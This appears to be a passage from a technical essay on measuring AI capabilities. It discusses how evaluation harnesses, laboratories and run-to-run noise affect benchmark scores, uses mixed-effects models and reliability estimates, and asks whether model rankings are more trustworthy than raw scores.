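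Two other projects handle the harness differently. *Messier* (2026) fits individual task results, keeping only each model's most successful harness on each benchmark, and gets a ranking close to the ECI's. *FrontierCS 2* (2026) rates each model together with its harness, so its index does not measure the model alone.

A single scale also cannot represent models with very different strengths. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the equation predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on a test of recognizing places from images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on the image test. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* describes a larger mismatch between models and people. Most people solve nearly all ARC-AGI puzzles but do little better than guessing on questions like GPQA's, whereas many models do the opposite. No single number per participant can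 reproduce both rankings, so the post fits four abilities instead.

### Estimating how much harnesses vary

A least-squares adjustment estimates an offset for each harness. A mixed-effects model instead treats the harnesses as a random sample from a larger set and estimates how much that set varies. For run $r$ of model $m$ in harness $h$,

$$y_{mhr} = \mu + a_m + b_h + c_{mh} + e_{mhr},$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $b_h$ the effect of the harness on all models, $c_{mh}$ the extra effect on one model and $e_{mhr}$ run-to-run randomness. The estimated variances of $b_h$ and $c_{mh}$ then go into the error bar. The result is a model's average performance over harnesses like those tested, with an uncertainty that includes the choice of harness.

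NIST's 2026 guidance compares plain averages with statistical models of this family, which it uses to split the variance and estimate how hard each question is. But an evaluator needs runs of several AI models on the same several harnesses to separate the harness's effect from the AI model's.

*MedicalHarness* has such data, with three runs of every combination of model and harness. On average over its four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variance, the harness for 12%, the particular combination for 12% and run-to-run randomness for 18%. With three runs per combination, randomness alone would produce a combination share of about 6%, so the true share is probably nearer 6% than the reported 12%. The shares also varied widely between kinds of task. When models had to find facts in long patient histories, the harness and the combination together accounted for 40%.

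Without the run-to-run part, the MedicalHarness shares are about 71% for the model and 15% each for the harness and the combination. Bulut's shares on SWE-bench Verified were 81%, 14% and 5%. Such shares depend heavily on which models the study includes, since adding a very weak model increases the share for the model without making any harness more reliable.

*DeltaScience* (2026), a benchmark of scientific problems, shows that changing the harness can affect scores more than switching between similar models. Changing the harness of one model, HY4, raised its score by 11.0 points, with a 95% interval of 6.7 to 15.4. Changing the model within a harness made a difference of only 5 to 6 points. Task difficulty explained 52.3% of the overall variance, and the choice of model and harness together explained 15.9%. The other 31.8% came from chance and from combinations of model and harness suiting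 some tasks better than others.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, applied a mixed-effects model to HAL's data. They define reliability as the share of the variance in measured scores that comes from lasting differences between models. If the number of tasks is unlimited and each model runs in $n$ harnesses, it is

$$\frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_c^2/n},$$

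where $\sigma_a^2$ and $\sigma_c^2$ are the variances of $a_m$ and $c_{mh}$. If the two variances are equal, one harness gives a reliability of 0.5 and four give 0.8, but more tasks don't help. On Online Mind2Web, Hardy and colleagues estimate that unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of the model ranking only from 0.148 to 0.153. Across the nine benchmarks, it ranged from 0.148 to 0.841 for models, compared with 0.935 to 0.994 for fixed pairs of model and harness.

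These estimates are uncertain because HAL used only two or three harnesses per benchmark. A related measure, the agreement between two harnesses' rankings of the same models, is 0.151 for Online Mind2Web, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577. A mixed-effects model can show this uncertainty, but it cannot make up for having so few harnesses.

Joint exercises, in which several government institutes give one model the same tests, could supply similar information about laboratories. With one model and three institutes, the estimated standard deviation between laboratories would typically be off by about half its value. If the three institutes tested five models, the fit could give each institute its own offset and still have eight degrees of freedom. The remaining disagreement would be known to within about 25%. The institutes would have to work independently, though, because agreeing on every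 setting in advance would remove the variation they were trying to measure.

### Whether to trust only the ranking

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book on benchmarks, argues that rankings of models are more stable than their scores. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable. If he is right about rankings, evaluators could publish a ranking instead of trying to reconcile the scores.

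The mixed-effects equation shows why this might work. One model's score in a randomly chosen harness has a harness variance of $\sigma_b^2+\sigma_c^2$. If two models run in the same harness, $b_h$ cancels from their difference, which leaves $2\sigma_c^2$. The difference is more stable than the score if harnesses mostly affect all models alike. On Bulut's SWE-bench shares, the harness variance is 10 for the difference and 19 for the score. In MedicalHarness, the two variances are about equal after a correction for run-to-run noise, so comparing models there avoids little of the harness error.

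METR's re-evaluation supports Hardt. All seven models in its table kept their order, although their time horizons changed by up to 57%. Hardy and colleagues also found scores less reliable than rankings on every HAL benchmark. Rankings also do not depend on the choice of scale, which is disputed. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that the roughly straight line of the ECI and the exponential growth of time horizons are essentially the same trend on different scales, and that neither really measures capability.

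But METR's seven models differ almost a hundredfold, which makes their order easy to preserve. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. If the scores follow a normal distribution, about one pair of models in four changes order from one benchmark to another. A harness can also change the order within one benchmark, as the reversal of gpt-oss-120b and Gemma shows. Rankings are most stable for models far apart in ability, whose order few people doubt. A government also can't learn from a ranking whether the best model is capable of a dangerous task.

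### What least squares would add

The ECI has one clear advantage over an adjustment of a single benchmark. It can compare models that have no benchmark in common, as long as other models connect them. But its documentation describes no equivalent of AME's influence table, which would show how much of a model's figure comes from each score. Epoch AI could calculate one. If the difficulties and slopes are known, the weight of a score in a model's capability is roughly

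$$\frac{\alpha_b^2\,p(1-p)}{4\sigma_b^2},$$

where $\sigma_b$ is the benchmark's scatter at a score of 50%. Suppose a model scores about 50% on both ARC-AGI and WeirdML, and both have a scatter of 10 points. The weights are 0.28 and 0.04, so ARC-AGI has 87% of the influence. A reader who suspected a harness problem in the ARC-AGI score would know that it could shift the result substantially, while a similar problem on WeirdML would matter much less.

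Influence shares would also reveal some arbitrary choices. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight in their fit, even with no new data.

The other addition would be a partial consistency factor to test each laboratory. Ho and colleagues examined how far scores fell from the fitted curves for different developers' models, but this factor would group the scores by who ran the benchmark. It requires scores from different laboratories for the same model and benchmark. Keeping only the highest score discards the disagreements between them, so Epoch AI would also have to keep the lower scores and record who produced each one and in which harness.
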